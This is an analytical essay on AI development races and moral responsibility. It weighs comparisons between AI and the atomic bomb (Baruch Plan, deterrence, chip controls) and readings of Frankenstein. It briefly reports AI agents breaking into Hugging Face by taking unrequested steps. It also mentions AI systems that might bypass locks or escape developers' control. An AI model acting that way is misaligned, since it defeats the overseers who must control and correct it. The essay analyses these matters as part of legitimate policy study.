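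It is unclear whether a later bomb would have been safer. If nobody had finished one before 1950, the United States could not have dropped one on Hiroshima, though other people might have died in an invasion of Japan or a longer blockade. Stalin might also have been the first leader to have the bomb, and the only one. An American physicist could fairly say that this would have been worse, but that justification for building the bomb assumes that doing so made a difference.

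### George the chemist

The last premise, that people are answerable only for the difference they make, is a moral claim. Bernard Williams tests a closely related idea in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, through the story of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and cannot find work, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins, and that the job will otherwise go to a man without scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

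Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, should tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams points out that this view makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses, he is therefore responsible, on this view, for the extra weapons research that the other man does.

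Consequentialism is a less comfortable excuse for George than it first appears. A consequentialist would say he should take the job because he will do less harm than his rival. If he then becomes absorbed in the work and does it as zealously as his rival would have, he loses that defence, although he can still say that somebody else would have done it.

Williams thinks the consequentialist answer is wrong in George's case. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life, and Williams argues that it is absurd to expect him to set it aside because another man's plans have changed the calculation. That would turn George into a channel between other people's projects and the best available outcome, so that his actions no longer came from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense". He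 does not rest his objection on how bad George would feel, because if taking the job is best, a consistent utilitarian has to regard those feelings as irrational and give them little or no weight.

A consequentialist can answer that George's integrity is of little use to the people the weapons may kill. Williams accepts something like this in his companion example, where an army captain is about to have twenty captives killed but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thinks that Jim should probably shoot, and notes that the captives "quite properly" have no interest in his integrity, so he does not think integrity always outweighs consequences. But Jim faces an immediate threat and can save nineteen people who are begging him to act, while George can only hope to delay a weapon a little by working less keenly than a man he has never met.

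Whichever way George decides, the premise that people are answerable only for the difference they make is too strong. If two people, unaware of each other, each put a fatal dose of poison in a man's coffee, each could truthfully say that he would have died anyway, and by this premise neither would be answerable for his death. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Someone who accepts this can still think that George should take the job, but not that the other man's eagerness relieves George of responsibility for what he does there.

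Lise Meitner refused to join the Manhattan Project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*. As far as anyone knows, her refusal did not delay the bomb, but if Williams is right, it could be justified anyway.

### Ten teams

The following example is invented. Ten teams are able to build a dangerous machine, and each has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, whatever the others do. The members of one team wonder whether it matters if they hold back. The chance that none of the other nine will go ahead is 0.7 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 4 per cent. The chance that somebody else will build the machine is therefore

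1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96 per cent.

Each of the ten teams can make the same calculation and be right, but if all ten hold back, nobody builds the machine. The table shows the chance that somebody builds it as teams drop out.

| Teams that might still go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 9 | 96% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

The chance that the machine is built falls by about one percentage point when the first team drops out, and by thirty when the last one does. A team that acts alone therefore gives up the machine and barely reduces that chance, while an agreement among all ten prevents the machine from being built. "Somebody else would have done it" is a good reason for a team to seek an agreement, but a poor reason for all ten to go ahead.

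An agreement that leaves out two or three determined teams achieves much less than one that includes them. In 2018, for example, Google's employees persuaded the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to develop AI for analysing drone footage, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

The 96 per cent also depends on the number of teams. If the example had two teams, the chance that the other would go ahead would be only 30 per cent. In the spring of 1939 the French had one close rival, though they imagined many.

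The 96 per cent figure also depends on the teams deciding independently. If all ten were waiting to learn whether the machine was possible, and either all or none would go ahead, the chance that another team would build it would be only 30 per cent. Real teams also watch one another. Suppose one team publicly withdraws, and this reassures the other nine enough to lower each one's chance of building the machine from 30 to 20 per cent. The chance that somebody builds it then falls from 97 to 87 per cent, about nine times the drop caused by a withdrawal that nobody notices. Similarly, a team that announces it is going ahead may push the others into doing so, and can then point to them as proof that it had no choice.

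Even if another team is certain to build the machine, holding back may delay it. A team two years ahead of its nearest rival can delay the machine by two years. The value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose the machine will kill 10,000 people a year until engineers perfect a safeguard, and they can work on the safeguard just as fast before the machine exists. Each year of delay then saves 10,000 lives. If they can only learn from a working machine, delay saves nobody, because the deaths start later but are just as many. And if the machine would also cure a disease that kills 20,000 people a year, each year of delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

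In wartime, even a short delay could be decisive. By Popp and colleagues' timetable, Germany had about four years, from the summer of 1940 to the Allied invasion of 1944, in which a plutonium bomb might have changed the war. Losing even one of those years would have ended Germany's small chance of building one in time. Delay can also give people time to discover that they are not in a race, as the Allies did in 1944, though by then the Manhattan Project had too much momentum to stop.

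### Should careful developers lead?

AI companies use the argument to justify developing AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

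The resemblance to George's case is imperfect, because the older chemist wanted George for his lack of zeal. George could do good by working slowly, but a company that wants to lead has to work at least as fast as its fastest rival.

Critics object that this reasoning helps to create the race it cites. OpenAI's founders feared Google. Some of OpenAI's employees then left to build AI more safely at Anthropic, and Musk fell out with OpenAI and founded xAI in 2023, also promising a safer approach. Each new company gave the existing ones another reason to hurry. Nearly every developer considers itself more careful than the rest, so nearly all of them can use the argument to justify going ahead.

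The companies can reply that they did not start the race. Google was already investing heavily in AI in 2015, and if one careful company had stayed out, its researchers and investors could have gone elsewhere. A leading company can also study the most capable systems directly, show its rivals that safety measures are affordable, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider.

Both sides may be partly right, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that a careless company's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful company's has a 5 per cent chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters, the risk is 12.5 per cent. If it stays out and the careless company is 80 per cent likely to build the system anyway, the risk is 16 per cent, so the careful company should enter.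 But if the added competition makes both companies cut corners, and their risks rise to 26 and 8 per cent, entering brings the overall risk to 17 per cent, and the careful company should stay out. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones. But a company cannot justify entering merely by being more careful than its rivals, because it also has to consider how its presence changes their behaviour.

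Some research on technology races supports the critics. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and safety work can increase the risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that a leader could keep its advantage for long. Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and he expects the key ideas in AI to leak in the same way, keeping rivals close behind and leaving the leader little time for safety work. If he is right, a careful company has much less reason to join the race.

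The companies' case would be stronger if they said in advance when they would stop competing. OpenAI did so in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise addresses the problem of the ten teams, because it gives a rival some assurance that it need not hurry. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival met the conditions, and by then it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that none did.

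## What the atomic bomb does and does not tell us about AI

Toby Ord expects AI companies' secrets to leak because those of Los Alamos did. He is arguing by analogy, as are people who say that AI needs a Manhattan Project or treaties like those that limit nuclear weapons. They all reason from the atomic bomb (the source case), which people know fairly well, to AI (the target case), which people know less about.

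### How an argument by analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. Two cases share known features, one has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Mars, like Earth, orbits the sun, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, so perhaps it has life as Earth does. These shared features are weak support, because many lifeless bodies also spin and orbit.

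In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with one column for each case. The rows show how the cases resemble each other, and the columns show how the features of each case are connected. Hesse thought the argument depends on the connections within the columns. In her view, the shared features must be causally related, in the source case, to the feature being inferred, and the target case must not lack anything essential to that relation.

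Her causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, and he correctly predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew only that this thirteenth feature occurred together with the other twelve in the laboratory, and knew of no cause that linked them.

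Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for cases like Franklin's. He asks how the shared features are connected to the result in the source case, whether by cause, correlation or proof. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target case, or whether something it depends on is known to be absent. Even a striking difference does not weaken the analogy if it has no bearing on the connection.

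Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which has led some scientists to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold hinders life, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for Mars back then.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on particular facts about its subject. If he is right, we have to judge the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb separately for each conclusion somebody wants to draw from it, rather than ask whether the two are alike in general.

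The atomic bomb was dangerous because splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, and AI has no such property. Brilliant scientists built the bomb in a hurry, in competition with a rival, and some of them were sorry, but none of this made it dangerous. An argument that AI must be dangerous because its development shares these features therefore fails, and the history of the bomb is no evidence of how dangerous AI is. Competition did make the physicists hurry, though, and it could do the same to AI developers, so a conclusion about haste is much more likely to apply to AI.

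### One precedent, opposite conclusions

In July 2023, shortly before his film *Oppenheimer* opened, Christopher Nolan told an audience in New York that leading AI researchers were calling the present "their Oppenheimer moment". He said the researchers were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences (Euronews, 2023). He feared that AI would one day be in charge of nuclear weapons, and wanted people held to account for what they do with their tools.

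Alex Karp used the phrase later that month to argue for building AI weapons. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, whose software helps American and allied forces select targets, and he disclosed that the company had a stake in the debate. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) quoted Oppenheimer's remarks about "technically sweet" problems and known sin, and granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified". He wanted safeguards on AI's connections to power grids, air traffic control and defence networks. But he argued that halting AI development would be misguided, because America's adversaries would not stop to debate. He ended by citing Einstein's letter to Roosevelt as a model of the swift action he thought AI required.

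Erik Torenberg, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used the phrase in a third way while Anthropic was resisting the American government's demands for military access to its models. In *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that a private company called McBombalds invented the atomic bomb in 1945. Its directors will let President Truman have one only if it has a switch that disarms it over populated areas, but they keep their own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more.

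Others want to copy the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against the idea. It describes a desert compound that rivals could watch by satellite, with many Chinese citizens among its researchers. It predicts that China would act before the United States gained permanent dominance or lost control of the system, and might attack.

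Their alternative also comes from nuclear history. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side in the Cold War dared to launch a nuclear attack, because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. They believe this threat already exists. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to agree on how such a conflict would escalate, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

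Here again, the writers disagree partly because they start the bomb's story at different points. Karp starts in 1939, the commission in 1942, Torenberg in the summer of 1945, and Hendrycks and colleagues in the Cold War. Nolan may have foreseen this when he told Mecklin (2023) that Oppenheimer was "the ultimate Rorschach test", and that anyone who claimed to find simple answers in Oppenheimer's story was ignoring part of it.

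Karp ignores what the Allies learned about Germany in 1944, the part of the history most relevant to his argument. It suggests that a country should keep checking whether it has a rival. He could answer that China, unlike wartime Germany, publishes capable AI models for anyone to inspect. That is a good answer, but it relies on a fact about China, and Einstein's letter does not strengthen it.

### What scholars have taken from nuclear history

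The academic literature is more careful. For the review she finished in August 2025, Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the wider web for works in English that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and those that made no recommendations. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

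| Problem area | Part of nuclear history | A typical lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development and governance | From the discovery of fission to the first plans for control | Ambitious proposals get a serious hearing for only a short time |
| International security | Deterrence and Cold War rivalry | Threats of sabotage might deter a bid for dominance |
| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and arms control treaties | Inspectors should concentrate on chips, because software is hard to monitor |
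| Domestic safety regulation | Licensing and liability in the nuclear power industry | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can help even when the similarity is slight, in reply to critics who often say the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. The comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states, and warnings about plans that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once considered equally bold ones. Her view fits the definition in Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), which defines analogy by shared relations between things that may have little else in common.

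She is right about concepts and bold proposals, because someone can borrow a word or take courage from a precedent without inferring that the target case will turn out like the source. But a warning that a plan for AI will fail because a similar nuclear plan did is an inference, and it needs the kind of connection Bartha describes. Borrowed concepts can also mislead. Hatz finds that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition over AI an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon, but politicians and journalists still use the term.

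Her choice of works also produces a selection effect, because writers who thought the comparison worthless would seldom write a paper drawing lessons from it, and few of them could be among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use nuclear history but weaker evidence of how much it helps them.

### Five differences and what they change

The atomic bomb was only a weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) therefore compares AI with nuclear weapons only when discussing its worst risks, and with the Industrial Revolution when discussing its effects on work. This difference weakens arguments for a ban on AI most of all. A country that gave up AI would lose a great deal, including medicines and software, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons loses no such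 benefits.

Like AI, nuclear technology has peaceful uses, but inspectors can usually tell them apart from military ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. No similar measurement separates AI models that design drugs from those that design poisons, because the same model may do both. Agreements on narrower matters, such as keeping AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons, avoid much of this difficulty.

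**State and private control.** The American government owned the first bombs, the factories and the secrets, and paid the scientists. Private companies develop most advanced AI and compete for customers and investors. Arguments about how physicists should have advised their government therefore apply only partly to an executive who can decide whether to release a product. This difference is the point of Torenberg's story, which works only because a bomb has no civilian customers. Taking over all the bombs in 1945 would have deprived nobody else, but a state that took over AI would also control a tool that its citizens use for their work and private affairs.

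Nuclear power is often a better comparison for private AI companies than the Manhattan Project. Private firms run many reactors under licence, and several countries make operators liable for accidents and require them to carry insurance. Governments could apply similar rules to AI developers without deciding whether AI resembles a bomb.

**Scarce material and copyable software.** Uranium-235 and plutonium are hard to make, so governments can limit the number of bombs by controlling the material. Hendrycks and colleagues treat advanced AI chips as the equivalent material. The parallel is fairly good while a developer is training a large model, because training takes huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. Even then, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

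A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Six kilograms of plutonium, roughly what the Nagasaki bomb contained, is enough for one bomb, whereas someone who stole a model file could copy it for almost nothing and run as many copies as their chips allowed. Some AI weapons may not need scarce chips at all. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) quotes a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers warned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". The case for controlling chips is therefore strongest before a model is trained and weakest after it has leaked.

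The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed what an atomic bomb does to a city. AI has already done some harm, but the catastrophe its critics fear most has not happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed think this makes agreement much harder to reach. They are probably right, though the bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement either.

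Some of the bomb's makers feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and cause a global catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton would accept a chance of no more than three in a million, and they contrast this with an AI race in which governments might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk. They date the discussion after Germany's defeat, but Compton's memoirs place it in 1942, and the figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. The physicists could calculate the danger from what they knew of nuclear reactions, and they found that the atmosphere would lose heat too fast to burn. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a future AI system, so developers could adopt Compton's limit but could not show that they had met it.

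A bomb in storage may leak or go off by accident, but it does not pursue goals. An AI agent can take steps nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Deterrence works on people who can choose not to attack, so it offers no direct protection against a system that its own developers cannot control, though it may reduce the danger indirectly if fear of sabotage keeps governments from building one.

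Sabotage is also a less certain threat than nuclear retaliation. A large nuclear attack would be unmistakable, but a rival would have to judge from outside whether a data centre was training a dangerous system. A wrong judgment could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

The difference also affects safety devices. American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent their use without a code. Hatz mentions a proposal for a similar lock on AI. A lock on a bomb has to stop thieves and disobedient officers, but one on a capable AI system might also have to stop the system itself from bypassing it, so the comparison with the bomb makes AI look safer than it may be.

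### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from the atom was talking moonshine. His remark has become a standard reply to people who doubt that AI will ever surpass humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Hendrycks and colleagues tell the usual version of the story, in which Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

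The timing depends on Szilard's later recollections, and the usual version makes Rutherford look more foolish than he was. He was speaking about experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and he was right that this could not power anything like a power station. Szilard had no workable method either, and fission was not discovered until more than five years later. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took the possibility seriously and had mentioned it to a senior British defence official.

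But Rutherford's statement was about what anyone could expect, and it was wrong. Fermi's reactor ran nine years after Rutherford's speech, and the Trinity test took place less than twelve years after it. This one case refutes the claim that a technology must be far off, or impossible, because a great expert says so.

Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic power does not alone show that today's AI sceptics are wrong. People remember him because events contradicted him, and they forget the experts who dismissed ideas that came to nothing. Enthusiasts have a poor record too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Suppose experts had dismissed a hundred technologies as out of reach for a generation, and five arrived within that time. On that record, a new dismissal would have about a 5 per cent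 chance of being wrong, which would still justify preparing for a technology that could kill millions of people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between showing that a conclusion is probable and showing that it is worth investigating. Rutherford's mistake is a good reason to investigate whether AI could surpass people, but it is hardly any reason to expect this by a given date. The performance of existing systems is much better evidence about timing. In 1933 nobody had a device that released useful energy from atoms, whereas researchers can now test AI models and measure how fast they improve.

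### The Baruch Plan

The American plan of 1946 for international control began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, for which Oppenheimer did much of the thinking. The committee doubted that inspectors could catch a country diverting uranium from its own peaceful plants. It proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. No country would then have an innocent reason to operate one, so merely finding a country doing so would prove a violation.

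Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. He presented it on 14 June, and within days the Soviet Union answered that the existing bombs should be destroyed first. In July, while the talks were under way, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

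Scholars draw different lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan because they explain its failure differently. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they draw the lesson that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing hostility between the two countries, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Some historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

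If the terms were to blame for the failure, the lesson applies well to AI. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. A treaty that froze the supply of AI chips while American companies were ahead would put China in a similar position, and Chinese negotiators would probably object for the same reason. If both sides made cuts in step, they might avoid this problem. But if Stalin would have refused any plan, however fair, we cannot learn from the episode how much fairness matters.

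The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1946, which made it hard to offer equal terms. It has no monopoly in AI, so equal terms should be easier to offer now. However, the solution that Acheson and Lilienthal's committee proposed to the problem of inspection would be harder to apply. Under that system, a country that ran its own uranium plant would have had no good excuse, but there are many innocent reasons to run a data centre. An authority for AI would have to let countries keep their data centres and check what they ran in them, which is close to the task that the committee thought inspectors could not do for uranium. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review think that inspectors could do it by tracking chips, if engineers develop the methods in advance.

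The failure of 1946 does not show that control is impossible, either. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the IAEA inspects their nuclear materials. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread. They see no such shared interest in controlling AI yet. If they are right, a proposal that fails now might succeed later, but the nuclear powers had to live through the Cuban missile crisis before they reached that point.

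### A single case

Every lesson from the bomb is limited because the world has developed nuclear weapons only once, which Zaidi and Dafoe call the "n=1 problem". Nobody can replay 1946 with a fairer plan or without Stalin to find out what made the difference. The countries that built a bomb later are not independent trials, because they knew it would work and had seen how the first two powers behaved.

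The optimistic lesson, that humanity survived the bomb and can survive AI, is the weakest. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years, since the Soviet Union's first test. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent in each of those years, the probability of avoiding one throughout would be 0.999⁷⁷, or about 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be 46 per cent, and at 3 per cent a year about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore some evidence against a risk as high as 3 per cent a year, but it barely distinguishes between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The chance of losing control of an AI system also depends on quite different things from the chance of nuclear war.

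Comparing AI with more historical cases helps if the cases fit the question. Makrehchi considers seven great changes, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies have absorbed such shocks before. But one of the seven is the exchange of plants, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, which killed most of the people of the Americas, so whether the shock was absorbed depends on which society we consider. Nor could such a list include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it.

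The table sorts the main inferences by how well they stand up to these differences.

| Inference from the bomb to AI | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An eminent expert may be wrong that a technology is far off | Survives | One counterexample is enough |
| A leader's secrets will leak | Survives, and grows stronger | Software is easier to copy than a bomb factory |
| A project can continue after its original reason has gone | Survives | Momentum depends on people and institutions, which both cases have |
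| Rivals will reject a treaty that preserves the leader's advantage | Survives, with some doubt | The motive carries over, but Stalin might have refused any plan |
| Controlling a scarce input will limit the danger | Weakens | Chips are needed to train a model, but anyone can copy the result |
| Mutual threats will prevent disaster | Weakens | They may deter governments, but not a system nobody controls |
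| A rival is racing, so we must build first | Weakens | The Allies were wrong about Germany, and China needs separate evidence |
| A great shock will bring about international control | Weakens | Hiroshima failed to do so, though fear of nuclear war later helped |
| Governments can ban AI as they might ban a weapon | Fails for AI in general | AI has too many peaceful uses, though narrower bans are possible |
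| AI is dangerous because the bomb was | Fails | The bomb's danger came from fission |
| We survived the bomb, so we will survive AI | Fails | There is one case, and its risks had different causes |

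## Frankenstein: the novel and its use in arguments about AI

Victor Frankenstein is a character in a novel, whereas the atomic bomb is a real case, though a single one. People who cite him alongside Oppenheimer and Nobel usually mean a scientist who made something terrible, repented and warned the world, but Mary Shelley's Victor does only part of this. Shelley published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818, when she was twenty, and revised it under her own name in 1831.

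### Victor and his creature

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Victor Frankenstein tells his story to Robert Walton, an explorer who has rescued him from the Arctic ice. As a student at Ingolstadt in Germany, Victor discovered how to give life to dead matter. He worked alone for nearly two years, dreaming that a new species would bless him as its creator. He made the creature about eight feet tall only because small parts would have slowed him down, but its size also made it stronger than he was.

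When the creature opens his eyes, Victor is so disgusted that he runs out of the room. The creature finds him in bed and stretches out a hand, and Victor flees again. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. He is then ill for several months, and after he recovers he neither looks for the creature nor tells anyone about him. About a year and a half after Victor's flight, the creature strangles Victor's little brother William, and a court condemns Justine Moritz, the family's servant, for the murder. Victor is sure that she is innocent, but he keeps quiet because he expects people to think him mad. After her execution he calls himself the true murderer, "not in deed, but in effect".

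The creature then confronts Victor in the Alps and blames him for what has happened. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he says. He tells Victor that he secretly gathered firewood for a poor family and stopped stealing their food when he saw that they were hungry. But people screamed, threw stones or beat him whenever he showed himself. He asks Victor to make him a companion, promises that the two of them will live far from humans, and threatens more killing if Victor refuses. Victor feels for the first time that a creator has duties to his creature, and he agrees to make the companion.

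Victor changes his mind in a hut in the Orkneys, with the companion half made. He fears that she might turn out far worse than the first creature, and that she might reject "a compact made before her creation". If the two had children, "a race of devils" might spread over the earth and threaten humanity. Victor tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride, and Victor pursues him into the Arctic.

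### A poor model of repentance

Victor's opinion of his own guilt keeps changing. After Justine's death he calls himself the true murderer, but later, while travelling in Britain, he considers himself guiltless though cursed. On his deathbed he tells Walton that he has been examining his past conduct and does not "find it blameable". He says he made the creature in a fit of "enthusiastic madness" and owed him happiness, but owed more to humanity, and so was right to refuse him a companion. This is a reasonable defence of the refusal, but it leaves out his flight from the laboratory and his silence during Justine's trial, for which he is much easier to blame.

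Victor's warnings are just as inconsistent. He urges Walton to learn from his example how dangerous knowledge can be, and refuses to say how he made the creature. But when Walton's sailors, trapped in the ice, ask to go home as soon as the ship is free, Victor tries to shame them into continuing, although several of the crew have already died: "Oh! be men, or be more than men." Walton turns back only because the sailors insist. In almost his last words, Victor advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, and then takes the advice back: "I have myself been blasted in these hopes, yet another may succeed." Shelley kept this remark, and the one about his blameless conduct, in the 1831 edition.

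Victor is a poor example of an inventor who repents, because by the end he has talked himself out of the remorse he feels for much of the story. In his defence, he is dying and admits that his judgement is disturbed. He also gave up the second experiment, although he knew the creature would punish him for it, and he never resumed the work.

The creature repents more plainly than Victor does. Standing over Victor's body, he tells Walton that he has murdered the innocent and hates himself for it. He says he will burn himself to death so that nobody can study his remains and make another like him. Walton loses sight of him in the dark, so readers never learn whether he does it.

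### Was it wrong to make the creature?

On the most familiar reading, Victor's fault was making the creature at all. Shelley's introduction to the 1831 edition gives this reading some support. In a passage that SparkNotes reprints, she wrote that any human attempt to mock the mechanism of "the Creator of the world" would be supremely frightful. The literary scholar Anne Mellor objects instead to how Victor made the creature. She describes the novel, from a feminist perspective, as being first of all about a man who tries to procreate without a woman. Her objection would not apply to every attempt to make an intelligent being.

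The preface to the 1818 edition, by contrast, warns readers not to attribute the hero's opinions to the author or treat the story as an argument against any philosophical doctrine. This is weaker evidence of Mary Shelley's intentions than it looks, because her husband, the poet Percy Shelley, wrote most of the preface, according to a note on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019). She wrote the 1831 introduction herself, but some thirteen years after the book came out. James lists many other changes between the editions in *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831*, so anyone citing Shelley's views should say which edition they mean.

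On this reading, the lesson for AI is not to build the most capable systems. The novel's best argument for that lesson is Victor's reasoning when he destroys the companion. He cannot tell what she will be like until she is alive, his agreement with the first creature does not bind her, and if the two reproduce, nobody can undo the mistake. AI developers face versions of all three problems, because they cannot fully predict how a new model will behave, one model's good behaviour does not guarantee its successor's, and software is easy to copy.

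Victor alone knew how to make a creature, so his refusal was enough to prevent a second one, and he could not have argued that somebody else would have made it anyway. An AI company has rivals, so its refusal alone would achieve much less.

### Was it wrong to abandon him?

In *Love Your Monsters* (2012), the French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argues that Victor's crime was abandoning the creature. The essay is about the environment. Latour thinks environmentalists who respond to pollution and climate change by renouncing technology repeat Victor's mistake, because they run away from what people have made. He considers unintended consequences normal and argues that people have a duty to keep dealing with them, as parents keep raising a difficult child. He gives the example of French national parks, which look natural only because people work on them constantly.

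Latour also reinterpreted the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a danger before scientists are certain of it. He took it to mean that whoever starts something must follow its consequences "all the way", whereas some of its supporters take it to require proof that a technology is harmless before anyone introduces it.

Karaali's essay on AI, *Can ChatGPT be a lovable monster?* (2024), takes up Latour's reading and stresses that the creature is innocent at first. For an AI company, staying to care for its creation would mean watching how people use its models after release, repairing faults, withdrawing a model that proves dangerous and paying for the harm it does. It would also be a reason not to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, because the company could no longer withdraw the copies. Hinton's resignation from Google differs from Victor's flight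 from the laboratory, because Hinton left so that he could warn people freely, while Victor told nobody about the creature.

Latour relies heavily on the creature's own defence. In the novel the creature is a murderer bargaining for something he wants, and Victor warns Walton not to trust his eloquence. Most of the evidence for the creature's early kindness comes from the creature himself. His account of his misery is believable, but it does not explain everything he did. He strangled William when he learned that the boy was a Frankenstein, and planted a stolen portrait on Justine while she slept so that she would take the blame.

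The philosopher Clive Hamilton objects that the plot does not fit modern technology. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, he rewrites it so that Victor is only a nervous assistant. The true maker is his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, who glories in the creature when he comes to life instead of running away. This version fits an AI company better, since the company continues to train, improve and sell its models. Such a company may give its models a great deal of attention without looking after the people they affect, and it could use Latour's argument as a reason to carry on building.

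### Was it wrong to release him without a plan?

The American political theorist Langdon Winner had earlier discussed the novel in *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977). He agreed that Victor neglected the creature, but he was more interested in the society the creature had to enter. Victor made something powerful and new without considering how it would live among people. In Winner's words, the creature was "created but not in a context of sufficient care", and with no place provided for him, he forced his demands on Victor.

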